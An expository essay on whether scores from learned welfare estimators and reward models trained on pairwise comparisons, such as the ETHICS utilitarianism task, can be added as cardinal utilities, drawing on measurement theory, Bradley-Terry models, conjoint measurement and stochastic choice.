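# Ordinal rankings, cardinal utility and comparisons between people in learned welfare estimators

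## Learned welfare estimators and what adding their scores assumes

A learned welfare estimator is a model that reads a description of a situation and outputs a single numerical score for how good that situation is for the person in it. Researchers usually train such models on comparisons. People judge which of two situations is better, and training adjusts the model until its scores rank the situations in the same order as the judgments.

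The interest in a single number comes largely from utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the right choice produces the greatest total welfare, summed over everyone it affects. A model that could score any situation for any person would supply the numbers to add. Whether scores trained on comparisons can be meaningfully added in this way is a question about measurement, and welfare economists had worked on much of it decades before anyone trained such a model.

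### The ETHICS utilitarianism task

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) released ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing how well language models predict everyday moral judgments. Its utilitarianism section, one of five, contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. For example, eating an apple that turns out sour ranks above eating a capsule of laundry detergent that turns out sour, and learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above learning it at your wedding.

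Because tastes differ, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to rank scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US. Seven other workers then re-ranked each neighboring pair, and a set of scenarios was kept only if a majority agreed with every comparison in it. A comparison could pass with four votes out of seven, and the training signal includes only the winner of each pair, not the margin.

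The model takes in one scenario $s$ and outputs one number $U(s)$. For a pair in which workers ranked $s_1$ above $s_2$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1)-U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This loss is large when the better scenario has the lower score, and it shrinks toward zero as the better scenario's score rises above the other's. In grading, the model scores each scenario separately, and a pair counts as correct if the better scenario scores higher by any margin. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 81.9% on the ordinary test set and 67.4% on a harder one, which they built from pairs that two smaller models tended to get wrong.

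Instead of training GPT-3 on comparisons, they prompted it to rate each scenario from 1 to 10, after giving it a few sample ratings that they describe as somewhat arbitrary. It ordered 73.7% of the standard test pairs correctly and 64.8% of the hard pairs, where RoBERTa-large, trained on thousands of comparisons, reached 62.9%. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) took the numerical representations that an OpenAI model assigns to the scenarios and found the single direction along which these varied most. Position along that direction ordered 73.9% of test pairs correctly, and they used labels only to determine which end was the pleasant one and where to put a cutoff. All of these methods give each scenario a number, but on different scales, and we cannot tell from pairwise accuracy which method gets the distances between scenarios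 right.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for not asking workers to score scenarios directly and fitting the model to those scores. The first is that workers would struggle to place scenarios of similar quality on a coarse numeric scale. The second is that "utilities are defined up to a positive affine transformation", for which they cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. A positive affine transformation multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

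The practical reason is reasonable, but the citation to von Neumann and Morgenstern is odd. They derived their result from preferences over gambles, such as a choice between a sure thing and a coin flip, whereas workers in the ETHICS task only ranked described events. Such rankings don't show how far apart the events are. An arbitrary zero and unit also don't rule out fitting to numbers. Temperature scales have the same arbitrariness, and thermometer makers resolve it by picking two fixed points.

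### Ordinal, cardinal and ratio scales

What a number means depends on which changes to the scale would leave its information intact.

Race placings form an ordinal scale. They give the order in which runners finished but not the gaps between them, so relabeling first, second and third as 1, 5 and 40 would lose no information. The same is true of any other increasing transformation.

Temperature in Celsius is on a cardinal scale, where ratios of differences have meaning and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is half the rise from 20 to 40, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But ratios of the readings themselves depend on the scale. A reading of 20 is twice a reading of 10 in Celsius, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

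Length is measured on a ratio scale. It has a natural zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, and a two-meter plank is still twice as long as a one-meter plank when both are measured in feet.

The ETHICS scores are interpreted as cardinal by appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern, but the accuracy figures measure only whether the scores rank outcomes in the right order.

### What the utilitarian sum needs

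Write $u_i(x)$ for the welfare of person $i$ if option $x$ goes ahead. With $n$ people, a utilitarian picks the option with the highest

$$W(x)=u_1(x)+u_2(x)+\dots+u_n(x).$$

Adding up everyone's welfare is one rule among several. AI Safety Book's *Social Welfare Functions* contrasts it with prioritarian rules, which give extra weight to the welfare of people who are worse off. Hendrycks and colleagues use the additive rule when they describe utilitarianism to computer scientists as telling agents to "maximize the expectation of the sum of everyone's utility functions".

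The sum includes one score for each person affected. A RoBERTa-large model trained on the ETHICS pairs gave 8.8 to "I saved 1,000 peoples' lives today" and 9.338 to the same sentence with a million. These scores may be about right as estimates of the rescuer's day, though they would be badly wrong as valuations of the rescue. The sum would also include a separate score for each of the million survivors.

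The sum first needs differences that mean something within a single life. Hendrycks and colleagues published a sample of that model's scores, with the warning that they are not ground truth, and the sample shows what is at stake. A mother's promise of $10 today scored 6.3, and the promise of $10 next month scored 4.8. A cup that is half full scored 0.2, and a cup that is half empty −1.7. So redescribing a cup moves the score by 1.9, while a month's delay moves it by only 1.5. Someone who wants a ranking can ignore that comparison, but someone who adds scores has to take it at face value. (The ranking has problems too: winning $100,000 scored 15.2 and winning $101,101 scored 11.5, which Hendrycks and colleagues call absurd.)

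Adding scores across people requires a unit that different lives share, as well as meaningful differences within each life. If an option raises Ana's score by 2 and lowers Ben's by 3, the total falls by 1. Doubling all of Ana's scores preserves the order of her situations and the ratio between any two differences in her life, but the option now raises the total by 1. A shared unit makes it meaningful to say that one person gains more than another loses, which is called unit comparability. The sum does not require level comparability, which would make it meaningful to say that Ana is better off than Ben. Adding 100 to all of Ana's scores raises the total for every option by the same amount and changes no decision.

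A pooled estimator, one model applied to everybody, gives the same description the same number whoever is living it. Its scores therefore share a unit, but only by stipulation, and in ETHICS the stipulated person is a typical American. Personal estimators, each trained on one person's comparisons, have no common unit.

Recent alignment theory contains the same assumption. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines a person's welfare from a deployed model as the utility it generates compared with choosing at random between two options, and then takes a weighted sum over people. Measuring from this baseline removes any constant that differs between people but leaves differences in units, so choosing the weights sensibly still requires a view on what one unit of each person's utility is worth. A similar problem arises in research on human surveys.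 *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) argues that researchers average well-being scores with little justification, and thereby implicitly adopt Jeremy Bentham's view that social value is total well-being.

Adding scores also requires a zero point when the number of lives varies. The zero point is the score at which a situation is neither good nor bad for the person. It doesn't affect the comparison if the same people exist under every option, but otherwise it can decide the answer. For example, one world might contain two people, each promised $10 today, and another might contain one person who has just won $101,101. On the published scores, the first world totals 12.6 and the second 11.5. Subtracting 5 from every score changes the totals to 2.6 and 6.5, which reverses the ranking. Both versions fit the training data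 equally well, because the loss contains only differences between scores, so any added constant cancels. For the same reason, the half-empty cup's negative score is no evidence that the situation is bad for anyone. The same problem arises within one life when someone adds up experiences and the options contain different numbers of them.

### Reward models and utilities fitted to a model's own choices

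Two other kinds of model output also take the form of one number per item, and the mathematics is close enough to invite confusion.

Reward models grade a chatbot's answers during training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe one that assigns a single score $r$ to a text and minimizes $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}})$. This is algebraically equivalent to the ETHICS loss, and they used the ETHICS utilitarianism pairs as one of their test tasks. Those pairs compare situations in somebody's life, but Askell and colleagues typically asked users to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, notes that labels of this kind come from single sessions. It argues that they favor responses that feel supportive in the moment, even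 at the expense of how things go for the user later. A high reward is therefore weak evidence about the user's welfare, whatever scale it is on.

The other kind is a utility fitted to a language model's own choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from pools of 136 to 168 per topic, and presented each sampled pair in both orders. It fitted a Thurstone model to the choices, in which each option's value varies with normally distributed noise and the option with the higher draw is chosen. Some outcomes involve saving people of a given country or religion, but an outcome's utility measures how strongly the language model favors it, which need not match how good it is for the people saved. The fitted utilities average zero by construction, so zero marks only the average of the pool, and adding very bad outcomes would raise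 the utility of every other outcome.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for a more meaningful zero point. They study what they call the functional wellbeing of AI systems, without assuming that the systems are conscious, and report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, notes that locating this point let them treat the fitted quantity as positive or negative. A zero point of this kind is the right thing to look for if the scores are to be added, but this one applies to the models' welfare and does not provide a zero for a score of human lives.

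### Welfare estimators in 2025 and 2026

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a close successor to ETHICS, collected pleasantness rankings for 26,670 videos and used them to train models that output continuous wellbeing scores. The paper also mentions earlier work that used scores from text to steer artificial agents, and it discourages deploying systems built on its annotations.

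There seems to be no published estimator from 2025 or 2026 that learns human welfare from comparisons in this way, though the literature is large and one may exist. Researchers still use the ETHICS pairs for other purposes. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses 13,700 of them to probe attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the task as a benchmark and reports about 70% accuracy for a model with no worked examples in its prompt.

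Researchers now prompt general language models to predict how satisfied a person is with life. This fits the definition of a learned welfare estimator, but the unit comes from a survey question. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 64,000 people in 64 countries. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, and the errors were largest for the least satisfied people. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models and 93,901 people. Within income groups, the standard deviation was about 2.17 points for human answers and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the predictions.

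A change of unit cannot explain that compression, because it would also have reduced the effect of income. The models slightly overstated that effect, at 0.24 to 0.28 points per income step compared with 0.22 in the survey. Some compression is not an error, since a forecaster who gives each person the average for people of that description would also produce too narrow a spread. It still matters for a sum, because someone whose life is going far worse than their description suggests is counted at roughly the score for that description.

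*RLVER* (2025) comes nearest to using such scores as a training target. Its simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100 that changes after each chatbot reply, and the chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. The user is a program, and the scale is not based on human comparisons. But reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a rise from 40 to 50 counts exactly as much as a rise from 80 to 90, and counts the same for every simulated user.

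## What a set of rankings determines and what it leaves open

Suppose a panel ranks four situations from worst to best as $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, without mistakes or disagreement. Policy 1 puts one of two people in $z$ and the other in $w$, while policy 2 puts one in $x$ and the other in $y$. Here are the scores of two estimators, A and B, with the totals a utilitarian would compute from them.

| | $w$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Policy 1 ($z+w$) | Policy 2 ($x+y$) |
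|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Estimator B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

A ranks policy 1 higher, while B ranks policy 2 higher. Yet both put all six pairs in the right order, so both have 100% pairwise accuracy, and no further comparison of these situations could distinguish between them. B's scores are an increasing transformation of A's (0 stays at 0, 1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 6). Any other transformation that preserves the order of A's scores would fit the panel's judgments equally well. Error-free comparisons therefore give only an ordinal scale.

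Order does settle some sums. Putting two people in $x$ and $z$ beats putting them in $w$ and $y$ on any scores that fit, because $x$ beats $w$ and $z$ beats $y$. The choice between policies 1 and 2 has no such shortcut, as rearranging the totals shows:

$$[u(z)+u(w)]-[u(x)+u(y)]=[u(z)-u(y)]-[u(x)-u(w)].$$

Policy 1 is better exactly when the gap at the top is larger than the gap at the bottom, and a ranking does not show which gap is larger.

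Averages have the same problem. If the two outcomes are equally likely results of one action, or two days in one life, policy 1 averages 2.5 against 1.5 on A's scores and 3 against 4.5 on B's. (A rule that looked only at the worst-off person would choose policy 2 on both, since it needs only levels.)

### Why the ranking loss has no finite best fit

Unlike accuracy, the training loss depends on the gaps between scores, but a lower loss does not show that the gaps are right. For a correctly ordered pair whose scores differ by $d$, the ranking loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.313 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Summed over the six comparisons, the loss is 0.827 for A and 0.781 for B. Doubling all of A's scores lowers its loss to 0.275, so A then fits better than B, and it still favors policy 1. If B's scores are also doubled, its loss falls to 0.272 and B again fits better.

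Once every pair is in the right order, stretching the scores further always lowers the loss on every pair, but no finite scores bring it to zero. So training has no best fit to converge to.

Statisticians have long known this about the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. The ranking loss is that model's negative log-likelihood, so minimizing it means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford worked out the condition under which such scores exist. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* states his condition in terms of sports teams: it must be impossible to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency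 of the MLE* (2021) describes the simplest case in which the condition fails, an undefeated item, whose best-fitting score is infinite.

The ranking $w, x, y, z$ fails Ford's condition wherever one splits it in two. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition as a requirement that a chain of wins lead from every item to every other. Meeting it here would take a chain of upsets from $w$ up to $z$. Finite scores therefore require comparisons that contradict one another. Whether the frequency of these contradictions measures the size of a gap is a separate question.

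Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately removed most contradictions from ETHICS by keeping only rankings that a majority of re-rankers confirmed and recording only the winner of each pair. Since a ranking contains no loops, Ford's condition fails in every set.

The labels do not even determine a complete order. Workers ranked scenarios only within sets, so the labels do not establish whether eating a sour apple is better than learning on your birthday that you have cancer. A model that ranks these two correctly has learned to do so from something other than the labels, such as its earlier training on ordinary text.

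### Where the gaps come from

A trained model does output finite scores, so something besides the comparisons must have fixed the gaps.

One candidate is the training algorithm and when someone stops it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyzes linear models trained with the logistic loss on data they can classify perfectly. As training continues, the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to the one that separates the data by the widest margin.

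Applied to four situations, each with its own free score, this result implies that the scores approach equal spacing, because equal spacing makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given overall spread. With scores in the proportions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the two policies tie at 3. If the dataset had included a fifth situation between $w$ and $x$, policy 2 would win by 5 to 4, and if the fifth had been between $y$ and $z$, policy 1 would win by 4 to 3. The gap between two situations would therefore depend on how many others in the dataset rank between them. Even this tendency is specific to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The same paper notes that Adam, a popular variant, changes it.

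Regularization, a penalty on large scores or weights, produces a finite best fit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats runaway confidence as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. This is a sensible fix for a model that steers a chatbot, but the penalty then helps determine the gaps between scores, as does the number of times each pair appears in the data.

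Suppose the training data contain ten comparisons of $w$ with $x$ and one of $y$ with $z$, with no contradictions, and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores. The best fit puts a gap of 3.9 between $w$ and $x$ and 2.1 between $y$ and $z$, so policy 2 wins by 1.8. Swapping the counts makes policy 1 win by the same amount. If the judgments are error-free, the nine repeats add no information about anyone's welfare. Hendrycks and colleagues also used a penalty, applied to network weights, with a strength of 0.01. This is an ordinary setting that people wouldn't choose on the basis of welfare gaps.

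The network also affects the gaps between scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. One is a public chatbot ranking with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. The other is reward modeling, where a response typically appears in a single comparison, so its score has to come from features it shares with other responses. The ETHICS task also requires scores for unseen scenarios, and the gap between two scores depends on how differently the network represents the two texts.

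In the sample of scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, being kissed by a beautiful stranger scores 8.0 and being kissed by an ugly one scores −7.9, a gap of 15.9 from one changed word. The gap between being promised $10 today and winning $100,000 is only 8.9. Some of the training sets share a first sentence, which may make the scores more sensitive to small changes in wording. Whatever the cause, even error-free rankings could not have established that the stranger's looks matter nearly twice as much as the money.

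A network might also be unable to order every training pair correctly. A finite best fit can then exist even though the labels never contradict one another. The gaps between the network's scores would depend partly on which pairs are hard for it to fit, and a pair can be hard to fit even when people clearly prefer one option.

Sun and colleagues do prove that, given enough comparisons, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true scores, up to an added constant. The proof assumes that true scores exist and that annotators' errors follow a logistic distribution, so it does not cover error-free judgments. The guarantee also weakens as choices approach certainty. Raising the predicted probability of a choice from 0.500 to 0.509 adds about 0.04 to the estimated difference between the two items' scores, while raising it from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 2.3. Sun and colleagues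 therefore recommend comparing items whose scores are fairly close, but filtering for agreement tends to remove those pairs.

### Which uses need only the order

All of this freedom is harmless for some purposes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The data are good enough for a given use if that use gives the same answer for every reward function that would have produced the same data, even in unlimited quantity.

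Choosing the single best option passes the test. Estimators A and B disagree about the policies, but both put $z$ first. Sun and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a reward model needs to be right only up to an increasing transformation, meaning that for any two responses, the learned scores and the true ones differ in the same direction. This is enough for a system that drafts many answers and keeps the top-scoring one. They therefore propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response won its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score. They tested such alternatives in more than 12,000 experimental runs.

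The result is correct about picking answers, but it does not support adding scores, because it depends on treating the gaps between scores as irrelevant.

Reinforcement learning is a less clear case, since it maximizes an average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model's scores vary too little, however accurate the model is. An increasing transformation can bring scores closer together without changing their order, so two reward models with identical accuracy can train a chatbot at very different speeds. The paper notes that existing benchmarks focus mainly on accuracy.

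Skalse and colleagues work out the consequences for an agent that acts over many steps and collects a reward at each. Most of the data sources they study are enough to compute the best way to act in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because the order of outcomes does not always determine the best action when actions have random results. If one action leads to $w$ or $z$ with equal chances and another leads to $x$ or $y$, an agent using A's scores will choose differently from one using B's. Skalse and colleagues also find that comparisons with logistic errors contain more information than error-free ones, because the error rates depend on the gaps between scores.

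Engineers can fix a scale when they need one. *InfAlign* (2024), for example, replaces each reward with a calibrated value between 0 and 1 that stays the same under any increasing transformation of the rewards. Each value is in effect the reward's percentile among the model's own outputs. Percentiles can be averaged, but the gap between two of them measures how many other outputs fall in between, not how much better one output is than the other.

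*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) addresses which increasing transformation to apply before adding rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It subtracts a reference score from each reward and takes $\log\sigma$ of the result, so that the sum corresponds to the probability that an answer is good in every respect. Applying this to estimator A's scores, with $y$ as the reference, preserves the ranking but changes the totals to −2.18 for policy 1 and −2.01 for policy 2, so policy 2 now wins. The transformation has a good rationale for the paper's purpose, but total welfare is not the probability that everything is satisfactory, so a utilitarian would need a different reason to choose it.

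Another option is to collect more than rankings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that ordinal feedback has fundamental limits, and reports that raters preferred models trained with cardinal feedback. This is some evidence that magnitudes are worth collecting, though the paper measures the quality of a chatbot's answers rather than welfare.

### When order alone gives a cardinal scale

The best reply to this skepticism is that rankings can contain information about magnitudes if the things ranked have the right structure. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a result of this kind in 1960. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey reached a similar one by a different route in 1964, under the name of conjoint measurement.

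Suppose a person's welfare depends on monthly income and commute, and that the two contributions add:

$$u(\text{income},\text{commute})=f(\text{income})+g(\text{commute}).$$

The person is indifferent between $3,000 with a short commute and $3,400 with a long one, so going from $3,000 to $3,400 is worth as much as the shorter commute. The person is also indifferent between $3,400 with a short commute and $4,000 with a long one, so going from $3,400 to $4,000 is worth that much too. The two income steps are therefore equal in value to this person, even though nobody asked how much better one option is than another. Repeating the procedure marks off more steps of equal value.

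Rankings can test the assumption of additivity. With two features, the central test is double cancellation. Take incomes $a,b,c$ and commutes $p,q,r$. If $(a,q)$ is at least as good as $(b,p)$, and $(b,r)$ is at least as good as $(c,q)$, then $(a,r)$ must be at least as good as $(c,p)$. Additivity requires this because adding the inequalities for the first two comparisons and canceling the repeated terms gives the third. With three or more features that all matter, a simpler condition is enough, namely that how a person ranks combinations of some features does not depend on where the others are held fixed. The domain must also be rich, meaning that features vary finely enough for a change in one to be matched by a change in another. Under these conditions, the additive scores are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which makes the scale cardinal.

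Skalse and colleagues show that, even when rewards are additive, what a ranking determines depends on the richness of the set of sequences available to compare. In their setting, an agent's total reward is a discounted sum over steps, so an error-free ranking of sequences can reveal how much one step is worth compared with another. In some environments, such a ranking fixes the rewards of all possible steps up to the choice of unit, while in others it fixes them only up to increasing transformations that keep zero at zero.

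So estimators A and B might not be equally good. If $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ belonged to a large family of situations with additive features, comparisons elsewhere in the family could show which gap is larger.

The theorem establishes that only one scale is additive over the chosen features, up to the choice of zero and unit, but not that this scale measures welfare. Suppose the total pleasure in an experience is its intensity times its duration. This product becomes a sum of an intensity term and a duration term only after taking logarithms, so conjoint measurement on those two features returns the logarithm of total pleasure. Suppose also that policy 1 gives one person an intensity of 4 for four hours and another an intensity of 1 for one hour, while policy 2 gives each of them an intensity of 1 for five hours. Summed over both people, pleasure is 17 under policy 1 and 10 under policy 2, but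 the sums of the natural logarithms are 2.77 and 3.22, which reverses the ranking of the policies.

Treating each hour as a separate feature would have recovered the original scale, because pleasure adds across hours. Both decompositions fit the same rankings of these experiences, so we need an argument from outside the rankings to establish that welfare itself adds across a particular set of features.

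### What text scenarios would need

For a welfare estimator trained on text, the additive route would need scenarios built from identifiable features that people can vary separately. Each feature's effect would have to be independent of the others, and the comparisons would have to trade features against each other closely enough to locate near-ties.

Independence fails in the ETHICS example of the cancer diagnosis, which is worse at a wedding than on a birthday. Most people would presumably rank an ordinary wedding above an ordinary birthday, so the ranking of the occasions depends on the news. Adding "a ruined celebration" as a separate feature could repair this, but the theorem requires features that vary freely, and a celebration cannot be ruined without something to ruin it.

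Sets that share a first sentence do not help much either, because they hold one part of the situation fixed and vary the rest. If every comparison of jobs keeps the same commute, the comparisons show which incomes are better but not how much a shorter commute is worth.

Even when utility is perfectly additive, an arbitrary collection of pairs may not be enough to determine it. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies the easy case, in which utility is a weighted sum of known features. With error-free answers to pairs that are supplied rather than chosen, a model can efficiently learn to predict further comparisons, but for many sources of pairs it cannot efficiently recover the weights. In the job example, if everyone prefers $8,000 with a long commute to $3,000 with a short one, the shorter commute is worth less than the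 extra $5,000, but it could be worth $10 or $4,900. A model with either weight predicts the comparison correctly.

Ge and colleagues show that a learner can recover the weights efficiently when it can choose which pairs to ask about, whether or not the answers are noisy. It can keep asking about pairs near the point where the preference flips. People are also most likely to disagree about those pairs, so a dataset that drops contested pairs loses much of the information that conjoint measurement would use.

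A dataset designed for this purpose would differ considerably from ETHICS. Its designers would cross several kinds of event with several kinds of circumstance, include comparisons in which both change at once, keep the near-ties, and check double cancellation before fitting a model. They would also have to restrict the model to additive scores, because an unrestricted network can fit the same rankings with any increasing transformation of those scores, even if the rankings pass every test.

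## Whether choice frequencies measure strength of preference

People don't always choose the same way between the same two options. Someone might choose a quiet evening over a party seven times out of ten, but a fresh meal over a burnt one every time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the more reliably people choose one option over another, the further apart the two options' scores are. If this reliability reflects strength of preference, noisy comparisons could supply the distances between options that an error-free ranking does not provide.

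### From choice rates to scores

$P(a,b)$ is the probability that a person chooses $a$ over $b$. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both follow from the same basic assumptions. Each option has a fixed value $u$. In each choice, a new random error shifts the value of each option, and the person picks the option with the higher resulting value.

The models differ only in the shape of the errors. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. This gives the Bradley-Terry model, with $s$ measuring how noisy the choices are:

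$$P(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[u(a)-u(b)]/s}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(a)-u(b)=s\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{1-P(a,b)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the odds of choosing $a$, so the gap in value is the logarithm of the odds times $s$. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed his model in 1927, used normal errors instead. The difference between two errors is then also normal, with some standard deviation $\tau$, and

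$$P(a,b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\tau}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u(a)-u(b)=\tau\,\Phi^{-1}\big(P(a,b)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Under an assumed noise distribution, the rates at which people choose one option over each of the others determine every score, up to an added constant and the size of $s$ or $\tau$. Setting one option's score to zero fixes the constant. The size of $s$ or $\tau$ cannot be determined separately from the choices, so modelers set it to 1, as the ETHICS loss implicitly does. Scores are then measured in units of the noise. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, or a choice rate of 73%.

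A noise-based unit has an odd consequence. Suppose two options differ by 2 in value. With $s=1$, a person chooses the better one 88% of the time. If fatigue doubles the noise, the rate drops to 73% and the fitted gap drops from 2 to 1, although the options matter to the person exactly as much as before. (Some theorists have proposed a related quantity, the just-noticeable difference, as a unit that different people could share.)

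The assumed noise distribution also affects the ratios between gaps. Suppose a person chooses one improvement 73% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Under logistic noise the gaps are 0.99 and 6.91, a ratio of 1 to 6.9. Under normal noise they are 0.61 and 3.09, a ratio of 1 to 5.0. This difference can change which of two plans ranks higher. Suppose one plan gives the person the 99.9% improvement and another gives six separate improvements of the 73% kind. With logistic scores the totals are 6.9 and 6.0, so the plan with the single large improvement ranks higher. With normal scores they are 3.1 and 3.7, so the plan with six small improvements does.

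More data could in principle distinguish logistic from normal noise. If a person chooses each of six ordered options over the one below it 73% of the time, logistic noise implies that they will choose the top option over the bottom one 99.3% of the time, and normal noise implies 99.9%. In 1,000 repetitions of that choice, they would be expected to choose the bottom option about seven times under logistic noise and about once under normal noise.

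### Debreu's condition

Gérard Debreu, whose work on additive features came up earlier, asked in "Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility" (1958) when choice rates can order differences in utility without any assumed noise curve. He wanted a utility function for which

$$P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d).$$

The inequality on the right still holds if $b$ and $c$ trade places, because $u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d)$ rearranges to $u(a)-u(c)\ge u(b)-u(d)$. The choice rates must therefore satisfy $P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)$ exactly when $P(a,c)\ge P(b,d)$, which economists call the quadruple condition.

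The first condition of Debreu's theorem is not quite enough alone. The second, as stated by Ryan (2015) in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, requires the options to be rich enough. If a person chooses $a$ over $b$ 80% of the time and over $c$ 60% of the time, there must be some option over which they choose $a$ 70% of the time, and likewise for every other rate between 60% and 80%. If both conditions hold, a suitable utility function exists.

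Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, note that this function is unique up to a linear transformation, which makes the scale cardinal. They also describe how to build the scale from stochastic midpoints. If a person chooses $a$ over $c$ exactly as often as $c$ over $b$, then $c$ lies halfway between $a$ and $b$ in utility. Finding midpoints of midpoints divides the scale as finely as one likes, much as matched trade-offs between income and commuting did for additive features. Plotting the choice rates against the utility gaps then gives the noise curve.

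So the cardinal reading of choice rates does not have to rest on an arbitrary choice between logistic and normal noise. It does require accurate choice rates for a dense set of options, with no pair in which a person always chooses the same way. A person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and will always choose a large fortune over nothing. Equal choice rates would then imply equal utility differences, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". Leaving such pairs out of the questionnaire is not enough, because their axioms exclude any set of options that contains one. They suggest exempting choices made with certainty from the definition but had not worked out the modified axioms. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) treats the extreme case, in which every choice is certain, and describes the difference-based utility function as "immaterial" there.

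### The argument from frequency to intensity

The case for treating fitted gaps as strengths of preference has four premises:

1. How strongly a person prefers one option to another drives the choice, apart from random error.
2. The chance of choosing the preferred option depends only on the strength of the preference, and in the same way for every pair.
3. Either the shape of that dependence is known, or the data are rich enough to reveal it.
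4. The data show how often people choose each option in a pair.

There is good evidence from many settings that people tend to choose the better option more often when the gap between the options is larger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes it as one of the most robust facts in psychology that people compare two stimuli, such as two lights, more accurately when they differ more. The same pattern appears in matters of taste. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee estimated how much people valued sums of money using only the bets they accepted about half the time. In the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often as the estimated gap in value grew. This is a stronger check than most because the choices that confirmed the pattern were not used to estimate the values.

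Inferring strength of preference from choice frequency becomes a problem when the same rule has to cover every pair of options. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum compare two corrections to a chatbot's answer: fixing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the corrected answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two corrections about the same importance.

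The rates may not be exactly equal, and 99.99% and 99.9999% would imply quite different gaps, but nobody could measure such rates in practice. The problem also occurs when choice rates are well below 100%. Suppose somebody is torn between a week in Rome and a week in Paris and chooses each half the time. If the Rome trip comes with a free coffee, they will almost always choose it over Rome without coffee, but will still choose it over Paris only about half the time. If choice rates depended only on gaps between scores, Rome and Paris would have equal scores, and the person would choose Rome with coffee over Paris as often as over Rome without it.

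These choices violate the quadruple condition, and no set of scores fits them. Ryan regards this as a major limitation of models based on utility differences, because people rarely pick an option that is plainly worse, however small the difference. People reliably choose the Rome trip with the coffee because the two Rome trips are otherwise identical, which makes them easy to compare.

In text scenarios, one option is often clearly but only slightly better than the other. If workers compared winning $100,000 with winning $101,101, nearly all would presumably choose the larger prize, whereas they might split 70 to 30 between winning a trip and winning a new bicycle. A score based on choice frequencies would then count the extra $1,101 as a larger gain than getting the preferred prize, even for someone who cares more about which prize they get.

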